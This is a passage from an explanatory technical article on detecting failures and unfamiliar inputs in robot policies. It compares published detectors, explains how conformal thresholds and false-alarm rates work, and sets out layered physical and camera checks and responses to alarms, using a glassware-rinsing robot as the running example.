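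Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with other detectors on four combinations of policy and simulated tasks. The table reports the same kind of timestep-wise accuracy that Römer and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues retrained two versions of SAFE with their own rising targets, and the table shows the better one. RND is an imitation score like the one in FIPER and is fitted only to successes.

| Policy | Simulated tasks | ReAP | SAFE | FIPER | RND |
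|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-10 | 0.701 | 0.622 | 0.559 | 0.584 |
| π0 | LIBERO-10 | 0.780 | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.751 |
| π0.5 | RoboTwin | 0.701 | 0.589 | 0.645 | 0.667 |
| Fast-WAM | RoboTwin | 0.651 | 0.578 | 0.541 | 0.537 |

ReAP ranked first in all four rows, mainly because its alarms came early. In three of them, another detector had higher accuracy, which ignores timing. With OpenVLA, for instance, FIPER's accuracy was 0.808 and ReAP's was 0.770. But FIPER's alarms came on average 81% of the way through a failed rollout, compared with 33% for ReAP, counting a missed failure as 100%.

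Training on failed rollouts didn't always help. With π0.5, FIPER and RND both did better than SAFE, although only SAFE had been trained on failures.

The predicted future seems to help the predictor. When Liu and colleagues gave the OpenVLA predictor planned movements from a different rollout of the same task, its score fell from 0.683 to 0.618, which would not have happened if it ignored the plan.

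On a real robot using π0.5, ReAP scored 0.818 for stacking plates, 0.718 for picking up cubes and 0.603 for folding cloth. SAFE scored slightly higher on the cloth, at 0.624. With 40 test rollouts per task, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, September 2026) aims to reduce the number of labelled examples a monitor needs. Its monitor starts from a vision-language model with four billion parameters and first trains on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, covering 12 tasks and two kinds of robot. In this stage, it learns to predict features of future images from the current images and the robot's commands, to infer the commands from the change between images, and to fill in hidden parts of an image.

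The monitor then trains on 52 or 100 episodes from four tasks. People labelled each episode with the current phase, such as "pick" or "place", any failure, and whether the task is complete. At run time, the monitor uses only recent camera images and the written instruction, so it can work with any policy.

Ajith and colleagues tested it on 66 further episodes. With 52 labelled episodes, it identified the phase correctly 93% of the time. Detecting failures took more data. The next table shows average precision for failures, which is another way to measure the area under the precision–recall curve.

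| Model | 52 labelled episodes | 100 labelled episodes |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMonitor | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Robometer, retrained | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-VL, retrained | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Gemini Robotics ER 2, a general-purpose model from July 2026, scored 0.33 with a few labelled examples in its prompt and no retraining. Task-specific training gave better results, at least on these tasks.

Ajith and colleagues also connected RoboMonitor to a program that starts a prepared recovery when a step fails. In 40 real trials of packing reels into a tote, RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures. The robot recovered from 13 failures and completed 35 trials. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, RoboMonitor detected 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11. Neither set had any false recoveries, but zero in 40 real trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

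Guardian, a vision-language model by Pacaud and colleagues, checks each step of a task by comparing pictures from before and after the step with a description of what the robot was supposed to do. Its developers generated examples of failures automatically, which saved some of the work of collecting them. Since Guardian needs the later picture, it could detect that a beaker never reached the drying rack, but only after the arm had dropped it.

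### Computation, data and unfamiliar tasks

Liu and colleagues timed several detectors on the same graphics card, with π0.5 as the policy. For detectors that depend on the policy, the times include running it.

| Detector | Learns from failed rollouts | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with no detector | – | 67 ms |
| ReAP, current images only | yes | 10 ms |
| SAFE | yes | 67 ms |
| logpZO | no | 77 ms |
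| ReAP, predicted future | yes | 81 ms |
| STAC | no | 224 ms |
| FIPER | no | 225 ms |

STAC and FIPER are slow because they sample 32 plans for every check. RoboMonitor needs about 180 to 200 milliseconds on a different card. SAFE and ReAP are faster, but someone has to collect examples of failure first. For the real tasks, Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on 40 to 200 rollouts per task and used additional rollouts to choose its settings and thresholds.

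Good results with one policy may not carry over to another. In Liu and colleagues' tests, FIPER's accuracy was 0.87 with π0 and 0.60 with Fast-WAM (guessing gives 0.5). The tasks differed too, so it isn't clear how much of the drop was due to the policy.

There is less evidence about tasks a trained monitor has never encountered. Two of RoboMonitor's four test tasks were missing from its unlabelled recordings, but all four had labelled training episodes. On the real robot, Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on rollouts of the same task they tested it on. They expect its performance elsewhere to depend on the range of tasks and failures in its training data. A monitor trained on dropped flasks might therefore miss a cracked one.

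A detector trained only on successes avoids this dependence, but an engineer still needs failures to test it. For the glassware robot, plan disagreement would be an easy signal to try first, since the computer already has both plans. Someone would have to record the arm dropping flasks, perhaps plastic ones, to find out whether the disagreement rises before a drop.

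## How is the alarm threshold set, and how many false alarms follow?

For any detector, an engineer has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. An image score has no physical meaning from which to derive a limit, so engineers usually decide what false-alarm rate they can tolerate and look for a threshold that produces it.

### Calibrating on 50 normal rollouts

Conformal prediction is the standard method for this. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version for flagging outliers. Suppose the glassware robot's engineer accepts a false alarm in 5% of normal rinses. The steps are:

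1. Record 50 successful rinses under normal conditions, separate from those used to train the detector.
2. Score every frame and keep the highest score from each rinse.
3. Sort these 50 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Use the 49th as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a frame scores higher.

For n rollouts and a target rate δ, the threshold's position in the list is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 50 rollouts and a target rate of 0.05, this is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49.

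The reasoning is the same as for the range of past conductivity readings. If a new rinse is comparable to the 50 old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when ranked with theirs. It exceeds the threshold only in the top two places, so the probability of at least one false alarm during the rinse is 2/51, or about 3.9%.

Some detectors leave out the "+ 1", including *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which therefore treats its false-alarm level as approximate. The omission makes little difference with 50 rollouts, where setting the threshold at the 48th-lowest score gives a false-alarm rate of 3/51, or 5.9%. Römer and colleagues had only ten rollouts for each of their real tasks, and with ten, even the highest score gives a rate of 1/11, or 9%. Guaranteeing a rate of 5% requires at least 19 rollouts.

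A constant threshold can be too high for part of a task. Suppose the robot's score is normally about 0.2 while the arm reaches for a beaker and 0.6 while water splashes off the glass. A threshold above 0.6 would miss a rise to 0.5 during the reach. Xu and colleagues compute the average score at each moment and add a margin, chosen so that only the target share of normal rollouts ever exceeds the resulting threshold. With a margin of 0.15, the threshold would be 0.35 during the reach and 0.75 during the splashing.

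Römer and colleagues tested both kinds of threshold and a simpler one that takes a separate quantile of the normal scores at each time step. The simpler one does not guarantee a false-alarm rate for a whole rollout, because every step is another chance to exceed it. Averaged over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, the constant threshold gave 13% false alarms, the average plus a margin gave 16%, and the separate quantiles gave 35%. All three are above the targets, probably in part because some test rollouts took place under changed conditions.

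### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that conformal guarantees hold even when the scores are random noise. A detector that scored each rinse at random would flag about 4% of normal rinses and about 4% of rinses with a cracked flask. The engineer needs recordings of failures to estimate the detection rate.

The 3.9% is also an average over all the sets of 50 rinses that the engineer might have recorded. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an "unlucky" calibration set can cause too many false alarms for as long as it is used. With the threshold at the 49th of 50 scores, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(2, 49) distribution, so it has a 28% chance of exceeding 5% and a 3% chance of exceeding 10%.

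A stricter rule reduces this risk. If the engineer records 59 rinses and sets the threshold at the highest score, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Bates and colleagues develop a similar guarantee that covers every possible threshold at once, though it can lower the detection rate.

More calibration data also helps. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples, which for a 10% target usually gives a true rate between 8% and 12%. Collecting that many 40-second rinses would take 11 hours. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) found that with 100 examples, the error rate varied so much between calibration sets that the average was a poor estimate of the rate for any one set.

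Robot experiments often have few normal recordings for setting the threshold. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) had seven for a two-armed robot that handled cables in a data centre. They aimed for a false alarm rate of 15% and repeated the calibration with 32 random splits of the data. Their best-performing score, the uncertainty of a model that predicts the next camera images, gave an average false alarm rate of 12%. A score based on the smoothness of the movements gave 35%. They attribute such differences between the target and actual rates to the small number of recordings.

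### When conditions change

Old and new rollouts are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to the probabilities. Successive frames of one rollout are not exchangeable, so Ward and colleagues reduce each rollout to its highest smoothed score. Whole rollouts can also stop being exchangeable, and Ward and colleagues list changes in the surroundings or the operator's behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as causes.

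The false-alarm rate can rise sharply if the scene changes after the threshold is set. Xu and colleagues set thresholds on normal rollouts of a real two-armed robot, then changed the starting scene, for example by crumpling the towel it had to fold. With some scores, the detector flagged every rollout, including the successful ones. They suggest that the robot was slower and jerkier in the new scenes even when it succeeded. Recalibrating on successful rollouts from the new scene usually helped, but this is only possible after the change. In simulation, thresholds set on normal rollouts still worked well after a camera moved by 10 cm.

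Engineers can try to anticipate changes by including them in the calibration data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added rollouts with extra objects, clutter or reworded instructions to the data for SAFE, the detector that learns from a VLA's features. On a real arm with the VLA π0, adding these rollouts to the calibration data raised the F-score, averaged over nine target rates, from 0.41 to 0.45. Adding them to the training data as well raised it to 0.54. Flagging every rollout would have scored 0.73, since more than half failed. The detector did better with a related policy, π0-FAST, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.77 for flagging everything.

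Checking whether new scores still rank evenly among the old ones can fail to reveal that the calibration is out of date. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the ranks can stay perfectly uniform after a drastic change, even if the score uses full knowledge of the original distribution.

### Small rates over many frames

A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on single frames may sound strict. At ten frames a second, however, a camera takes 600 frames a minute, so the detector raises six false alarms a minute on average. If a rollout has 220 frames and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

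1 − 0.99²²⁰ ≈ 89%

To bring this down to 5%, the rate per frame would have to be about 0.023%, or one frame in 4,300.

Frames from a robot are not independent, which changes the pattern of false alarms but not their average number. Suppose the 220 frames come in 11 independent blocks of 20 nearly identical frames, so that either every frame in a block raises a false alarm or none does. The chance of at least one alarm falls to 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%. The average is still 2.2 flagged frames per rollout, because each block that raises an alarm adds 20 flagged frames.

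Many monitors require several high scores in a row. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) requires three, so that a single noisy frame can't trigger an alarm. If 1% of normal frames crossed the threshold, each independently of the others, three in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. But if each false crossing had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the crossings would come in bursts averaging ten frames, with 0.6 bursts a minute. Since 81% of the bursts would last at least three frames, the rule would only reduce false alarms from 0.6 to about 0.5 a minute. It also delays each alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a gripper moving at 250 mm per second travels 50 mm.

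Averaging or adding scores over a longer window has a similar effect. When Römer and colleagues used only the latest score, their detectors flagged most of the successful rollouts. Adding up recent scores greatly reduced false alarms, with only a slight delay in detection.

Another approach limits the chance of a false alarm over a run of any length. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a running product that starts at 1. For example, the detector could multiply it by 3 when a frame's score is among the highest 10% of normal scores, and by 7/9 otherwise. The average factor on normal frames is then 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. If the alarm sounds when the product reaches 20, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 1/20, or 5%, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The theorem requires the average factor to be at most 1 whatever the earlier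 frames were like, but the average can rise above 1 after an unusual frame, because the next frame is usually more likely to be unusual too. The engineer could instead update the product once per rinse, but the alarm would then come too late to save the first flask.

Calibrating on each rollout's highest score accounts for the repeated chances of a false alarm within a rollout, but false alarms still add up over a day. A robot that does 90 rinses an hour for eight hours completes 720. At a 5% false-alarm rate per rinse, it would stop unnecessarily about 36 times.

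The length of a rollout also affects a detector's test scores. Many tests end a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but let failures run to the time limit, so successes offer fewer chances for a false alarm. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, replaced the detector with a clock that used no camera or other sensor and raised an alarm once a rollout had lasted unusually long. On a simulated block-pushing task, the clock's accuracy was 0.97, while FIPER's was 0.71. FIPER flagged 56% of the successes, and the clock flagged 6%. In a separate experiment with 816 rollouts, changing only the rule for ending a rollout raised the clock's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.97. The clock did not significantly beat FIPER on timestep-wise accuracy, which penalises late alarms.

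### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a detector has the rates that *VLA-Scope* reports for a robot's starting inputs, 84.57% detection and 6.20% false alarms, and one start in 100 is OOD. The share of alarms that are right is

0.01 × 0.8457 / (0.01 × 0.8457 + 0.99 × 0.0620) ≈ 12%

The share depends heavily on how often OOD inputs occur:

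| OOD starts | Correct alarms per 10,000 starts | False alarms per 10,000 starts | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 846 | 558 | 60% |
| 1 in 100 | 85 | 614 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 619 | 1.3% |

Test sets can hide this problem because they usually contain many OOD inputs. In the data behind these rates, 1,400 of 1,900 starts were OOD, so about 97% of the alarms were correct. If only one start in 100 were OOD, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.85% for half of the alarms to be correct. Raising the threshold could achieve that but would also lower the detection rate.

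If the pictures only need sorting later, the engineer can limit the share of false alarms directly. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard statistical procedure, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, keeps the average share below a chosen level. For each picture, it uses a p-value:

(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

To flag a single picture out of 100 while keeping false alarms below 10%, the method requires a p-value of at most 0.1%. With 50 calibration pictures, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so reaching 0.1% would take at least 999 calibration pictures. The method also needs the whole batch of pictures at once, so it can help choose which of the day's pictures to inspect but can't signal the arm to stop.

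### A monitor that warned three times per rollout

Accumulation and rarity both affected the OpenVLA monitor in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026). Mahato and Ren fitted the monitor to rollouts with part of the view covered, which had cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. They recorded the features from one layer of the network at every step and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

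The best probe's AUROC was 0.972 on failed attempts with a covered view and 0.689 when the camera image jittered. An alternative score, based on how much the policy's actions varied when the image shifted slightly, reached 0.496 on the covered views. The colour shift caused no failures, so it couldn't be used to test the probe. The lack of failures is odd because the policy failed in 43 of 100 attempts with ordinary images, and the paper doesn't explain it.

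Even the 0.972 is less impressive than it looks, because only a small share of steps fell within the 15 before a failure. The probe's average precision was 0.352, so most steps with fairly high scores were not close to a failure.

Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from rollouts with ordinary images, and required two crossings in a row to trigger a warning. The probe still gave 3.32 warnings per rollout, and probes on two other layers gave about four. Each warning lasted three steps, and warnings were active 2.63% of the time, which implies about 380 steps per rollout. If the crossings had been independent, two in a row would have occurred about 0.9 times per rollout. The higher count suggests that the crossings came in bursts.

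These warnings came from the same rollouts that set the threshold, so they don't measure the false-alarm rate on new rollouts. Some may also have been justified, since the policy often fails with ordinary images.

Mahato and Ren also caution that the AUROC figures may partly reflect the probe's exposure to similar situations in training, because the training and test rollouts used the same tasks, starting states and random seed. The jitter test also reused the starting states. They conclude that the features can separate the steps before a failure from other steps in hindsight, but not that the probe would predict failures in new rollouts. Automatic rules, which nobody checked by hand, determined when each failure began.

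### Comparison with a conductivity limit

The engineer can set a conductivity alarm without recording any normal rinses. If the limit is 1.1 µS/cm, setting the alarm at 0.95 µS/cm allows for the instrument's known error.

False alarms need not accumulate either. Suppose the water's true conductivity is 0.60 µS/cm and the readings have Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A false alarm then requires an error of seven standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in a trillion per reading. At ten readings a second, the chance of any false alarm in a year is about 0.04%. If the water were normally at 0.90, false alarms would be common. The engineer would see this from the readings and could buy a more precise instrument or improve the water supply.

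The limit also stays the same whether contamination occurs once a week or once in ten years, because the same amount of salt is unacceptable either way. With an image detector, a threshold that works well when one rinse in ten is OOD may be useless when only one in 1,000 is, because nearly every alarm would be false.

A technician who doubts a conductivity alarm can measure the same water with a second calibrated instrument, which is unlikely to have the same fault, whereas rerunning the image detector on the same picture gives the same score.

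## How can physical checks and image detectors work together on a robot?

The glassware robot's conductivity probe can't detect a funnel on the rack, and its camera can't detect dissolved salt. An engineer can use both by layering the checks, with the simplest and most dependable first and the learned image detector last.

### Three layers of checks

The first layer sets limits on force, speed and conductivity. The arm's safety controller should enforce the force and speed limits separately from the computer that runs the policy, so that they apply whatever movements the policy outputs. The second layer checks whether the camera is delivering a usable picture. The third is an image detector, which checks whether a usable picture is unfamiliar.

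| Check | A hazard it catches | A hazard it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit | The gripper presses a flask hard against the rack | A broken edge cuts someone's hand at low force |
| Speed limit | The policy commands 400 mm per second | The arm slowly tips a flask over |
| Conductivity limit, probe in the drain | Salty detergent is still coming off the glass | The water misses the beaker and runs straight into the drain |
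| Simple camera checks | The picture has frozen | A funnel stands on the rack, sharp and well lit |
| Image detector | A coil of cable lies in the basin | The rack looks normal, but the water pressure is low |

Adding a physical sensor can sometimes fill a gap better than improving the image detector. A pressure gauge would detect the low water pressure. A force sensor in the wrist could weigh each empty vessel, which would help detect the clear plastic beaker that is hard to detect from images. If a glass beaker weighs 100 grams and a plastic one of the same size weighs 30, a lower limit of 70 grams separates them.

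The robot can also use how a reading changes over time. Water running off a dirty beaker should conduct well at first, then less as the beaker gets cleaner. If the drain reading matches clean water from the first second, either the beaker was already clean or the water missed it. The robot could then check the beaker's position with its camera.

Layers of checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If one check misses 20% of cases of some hazard, another misses 30%, and the misses are independent, only 6% of cases get past both. But if the gripper hides a funnel from the camera, both camera layers miss it.

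A physical limit should also never be relaxed because the camera image looks familiar. If the image detector could raise the speed limit whenever the scene looked normal, mistaking an unfamiliar scene for a normal one would also loosen the limit meant to protect against that mistake.

### Simple camera checks

Four common camera faults each have a simple measurement:

| Fault | What to measure | Sign of the fault |
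|---|---|---|
| Wrong exposure | Share of pixel values near 0 or 255 | A large share at either end |
| Blocked or steamed-up lens | Spread of brightness across the picture | Almost no spread |
| Blur | Strength of fine edges | Weak edges everywhere |
| Frozen picture | Difference between successive frames | No difference at all |

A common measure of sharpness is the variance of the Laplacian. For each pixel, the Laplacian is the sum of the four neighbouring values minus four times the pixel's own value. It is close to 0 in smooth areas and far from 0 at sharp edges, so its variance across the picture falls when the picture blurs.

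In a single row of pixels, the Laplacian at each pixel is the sum of its two neighbours minus twice its own value. At a sharp edge, the values might be 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200. The Laplacian is then 150 on one side of the edge, −150 on the other and 0 elsewhere, so its squares add up to 45,000. If blur spreads the same edge over several pixels, the values might be 50, 80, 110, 140, 170, 200. The Laplacian is then 30 at one end and −30 at the other, and its squares add up to 1,800.

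A frozen picture is particularly dangerous because an old picture of a normal rack still looks normal, so an image detector can't catch it. Sensor noise usually makes successive frames differ slightly even when nothing moves, so an exact repeat suggests that the camera or its connection has stalled. Heavy compression can remove that noise and make live frames identical too, but the robot can also check the picture against its joint sensors. If no pixel has changed after those sensors show the gripper moving 20 mm, the picture is out of date.

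These checks resemble limit checks because each one measures a single property, and an abnormal reading has a few known causes. A technician can test them by covering the lens, switching off the lamp or unplugging the camera. An alarm also helps the technician choose a remedy, such as wiping the lens.

The limits are harder to justify. Dario and colleagues' OOD monitor for runway images, which is close to a set of simple camera checks, rejected many images that the network had handled correctly. Its limits came from the range of the training images, so they showed what was usual in training rather than what the network needed to work correctly.

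Engineers could instead base the limits on how image changes affect the robot's movements. For the glassware robot, an engineer could brighten recorded wrist images in steps, as Guérin and colleagues did with photographs, and note the brightness at which the policy's planned movements start to differ from the technician's by more than 2 mm. An exposure limit just below that point would reflect a decision about acceptable error, like the limit on salt in water. The engineer would have to repeat the test after retraining the policy.

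Setting a limit for blur is harder because the blur measure also depends on the scene. A sharp picture of a blank wall can score as blurred because it has few edges, and a moving wrist camera takes blurred pictures even when it works properly. Motion blur caused many of the false alarms in Santhanam and colleagues' door-handle experiment. The glassware robot could avoid both problems by pausing before each rinse to photograph a printed card.

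### Restricting the workplace

An engineer can also make unfamiliar images less common. An enclosure with its own lamps keeps out sunlight, and a tray with fitted slots holds each vessel in place. A list of permitted vessels specifies whether a red cup is allowed on the rack.

Each restriction reduces the number of combinations to test. Suppose the robot might encounter five kinds of lighting, four rack positions, three camera angles and six types of vessel. That makes 360 combinations, and testing each with ten 40-second rinses would take 40 hours. Fixing the lighting and camera angle leaves 24 combinations, which would take less than three hours to test.

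Fixing the camera in place is probably the most valuable of these measures. In *VLA-Scope*, changing the camera's position led to failure more often than any of the other six kinds of change. A wrist camera has to move with the arm, but its mounting can be rigid, and the robot can check the mounting against the printed card.

To do this, the arm moves to the same position before each rinse and measures where the card's corners appear in the picture. If the camera has shifted sideways by a distance d, a card at distance Z moves in the picture by

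f · d / Z

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 500 and the card 300 mm away, a shift of 2 mm moves the corners by 3.3 pixels. Turning the camera by half a degree moves them by about 4.4 pixels. If the gripper can tolerate an error of 2 mm, the engineer can set the limit at 3 pixels. This is a true limit check on an image, because geometry relates the measured number to the error that matters. It also raises an alarm if someone has moved the card or the rack, which is useful in itself.

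A fixed second camera above the rack would make other simple methods practical. For example, the computer could compare each picture with a reference image of the empty tray, since the camera's background would stay still. It would still have to distinguish a misplaced flask from the arm's shadow.

Restrictions make the robot less flexible, and they don't prevent every change. Lamps fade, and a new supplier's flasks may differ slightly in shape. Someone can also leave the enclosure open, though a door switch would detect that more reliably than an image detector.

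### Responses to an alarm

The robot can respond to an alarm by stopping, slowing down, retreating or asking a person for help. The best choice depends on what the alarm indicates and what the arm is doing.

Slowing down is a good response to a weak warning from the image detector because the robot can keep working while the detector examines more images, and the arm needs much less distance to stop. At 250 mm per second, the arm travels 25 mm during a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and another 25 mm while braking, for a total of 50 mm. At 50 mm per second, with the same reaction time and deceleration, it travels 5 mm before braking and 1 mm while braking, for a total of 6 mm.

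Retreating makes sense when the camera has failed but the joint sensors still work. The arm can retrace the path it has just taken, which was clear a moment ago. Someone may have reached into it since then, so the force and speed limits must stay active.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a VLA that asks a person for help when a learned estimate of its uncertainty is high. Its average success rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than when it made the same number of requests at random. The learned estimate also gave a better balance between successes and requests than either image novelty, measured by distance in DINO features, or the entropy of the planned actions.

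*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) matches the response to the kind of uncertainty, from asking the user to collecting new training data. When two flasks fit the instruction "rinse the flask", the technician can point to one. But if the policy has never learned to hold a round-bottomed flask, the technician has to show the robot how.

Stopping a robot can cause harm. If the arm stops while pouring acid, the acid keeps flowing. If it stops with someone's hand trapped against the rack, the hand stays trapped until the gripper opens or the arm backs away. Cutting the power can make a gripper drop its flask if only the motor keeps the gripper closed, while a spring-closed gripper would keep hold. An engineer therefore has to define a safe response for each stage of the task, such as tilting the bottle upright before stopping.

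A conductivity alarm may not require the arm to stop. If the water coming off the glass is still too salty, the robot can keep rinsing. If the supply water is too salty, the robot should set the flask down and wait.

### An emergency stop on a small car

In an early test, *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021) connected an image detector directly to the brakes of a Duckiebot, a low-cost miniature car for teaching and research. The emergency stops succeeded 87.5% of the time, according to Duckietown, the project behind the car.

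The detector was a β-VAE, a type of autoencoder that Wang and colleagues later used for robot navigation. The β sets how strongly training keeps the compressed numbers close to a standard distribution. The detector ran on the car's small computer, along with the lane-following and motor-control programs.

Yuhas and colleagues found that a lower threshold made the car stop further from an obstacle on average but caused more false alarms. Results also depended on how long the detector took to process an image. *Demo Abstract* (2022) later demonstrated an OOD detector stopping a small robot in real time while the same computer ran lane following and object detection.

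An emergency stop suits a small car on a test track because the car can stand still without causing harm. A full-size car might have to leave its lane before stopping, and the glassware robot might have to put down its flask.

### Gauge inspection with a Spot robot

A robot can choose a better response if its detector separates familiar problems from unfamiliar ones. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, which inspected gauges with a zoom camera under remote control.

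Views that could produce a wrong reading, such as a partly hidden needle or a steep angle, counted as known failures. Glare, shadows, blur and other conditions that prevented any reading counted as OOD. A wrong reading is more dangerous than a missing one because it can hide a fault in the equipment.

Ho and colleagues' system uses two networks that predict a compressed version of the next video frame. One was trained on 14 videos of successful inspections and the other on 14 videos of known failures. Each network should predict videos like those it was trained on well and other videos badly. A network's score for a video is its largest prediction error, and each network has its own threshold.

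| Error of the success network | Error of the failure network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below its threshold | Above its threshold | Success |
| Above its threshold | Below its threshold | Known failure |
| Above its threshold | Above its threshold | OOD |

If both errors stay below their thresholds, the rule gives no result.

Ho and colleagues set the thresholds from separate calibration videos and tested the system on 135 other videos, each about ten seconds long. The table compares thresholds set at the 90th and 95th percentiles of the calibration scores.

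| Correct answer | Videos | Correct at the 90th percentile | Correct at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 45 | 41 (91%) | 34 (76%) |
| Known failure | 37 | 34 (92%) | 33 (89%) |
| OOD | 53 | 48 (91%) | 41 (77%) |

Raising the threshold here reduced the number of correctly identified successes, because a success must also exceed the failure network's threshold. With a single detector, a higher threshold would let more successes through. Ho and colleagues compared seven scores and several thresholds on these videos, so the best combination would probably do slightly worse on new ones. None of the scores was a simple sharpness check, which might have caught many of the blurred videos.

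After a success, Spot waits for a command to go to the next gauge. After a known failure, it records the gauge and returns to it after visiting the others. If an out-of-distribution picture is blurred because the gauge is far away, the camera zooms in and the system tries again.

On the recordings, the system usually reached its result two to four seconds before a human observer. On the actual robot, each classification took about three minutes, mainly because Spot had to send its pictures to an outside computer. That delay is acceptable for reading a gauge but too long when a flask is slipping from the gripper.

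If the glassware robot closes its gripper beside a beaker, it could treat this as a known failure and try again. An unknown object on the rack would require a technician.

### A robot that stops when unsure

Alarms can also guide training. In November 2026, the Technical University of Munich announced a VLA-controlled robot that stops and waits for help when it is unsure. A researcher then works through the movement with the robot, which produces new training data. *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (idw, 2026) reports that retraining on these situations reduces the training required by up to 20%.

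WATTBA's Dutch news article *Robot van TU München stopt bij twijfel en leert nieuwe taken* (2026) calls the system CLARE. But *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a different part of the announcement, how a VLA can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The method adds a small network, called an adapter, for new skills and leaves the original VLA unchanged. It also trains an autoencoder on each task's features to help select the right adapter, since the autoencoder with the smallest reconstruction error indicates the closest match.

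CLARE succeeded in 64% of attempts (ten per task) on a real arm that had learned five tasks in sequence. A policy retrained on a mixture of old and new data succeeded in 40%. These experiments didn't test whether the robot stops when unsure. CLARE always selects the closest adapter, even if none is a good match.

The uncertainty estimate and the saving in training probably come from another paper by the same group. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, train two copies of a VLA on the same data in different orders. At every step from noise to plan, each copy outputs a velocity, the direction and speed at which the plan should change. The uncertainty score is the average over these steps of

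[s / (1 − s)] · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two copies' velocities for the same unfinished plan, and s rises from 0 (pure noise) towards 1 (a finished plan). The weight s/(1 − s) is 0.11 at s = 0.1 and 9 at s = 0.9, so differences between the velocities count far more late in the process.

The group used this score to decide which demonstrations to collect for ten simulated tasks. In each of 15 rounds, they computed the average uncertainty Uₖ for each task k and chose tasks with probability proportional to

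Uₖ^τ

where τ controls how strongly the choice favours uncertain tasks. With τ = 2, a task with twice the uncertainty of another is four times as likely to be chosen. Within the chosen task, they requested a demonstration from the most uncertain starting scene. Half of the data for retraining came from earlier tasks, to prevent forgetting.

After 75 new demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 67% of attempts, compared with 55% when the demonstrations were chosen at random. To reach similar performance, the method needed at least 22% fewer demonstrations than the other uncertainty scores and about 50% fewer than random choice. The 22% figure is probably the source of the announcement's 20%. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right tasks, and less from choosing the most uncertain scenes within them.

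In this experiment, the uncertain scenes came from a prepared set of starting scenes rather than from stops during work. A separate test used the score as an alarm during rollouts. The alarm caught 79% of failures with an accuracy of 67%. That implies false alarms in roughly 40% to 45% of successful rollouts, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would often get help it didn't need.

The June 2026 experiments in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) were all in simulation. An October version added three tasks on a real robot. Choosing demonstrations by uncertainty raised the average success rate from 39% to 47% with the same number of demonstrations.
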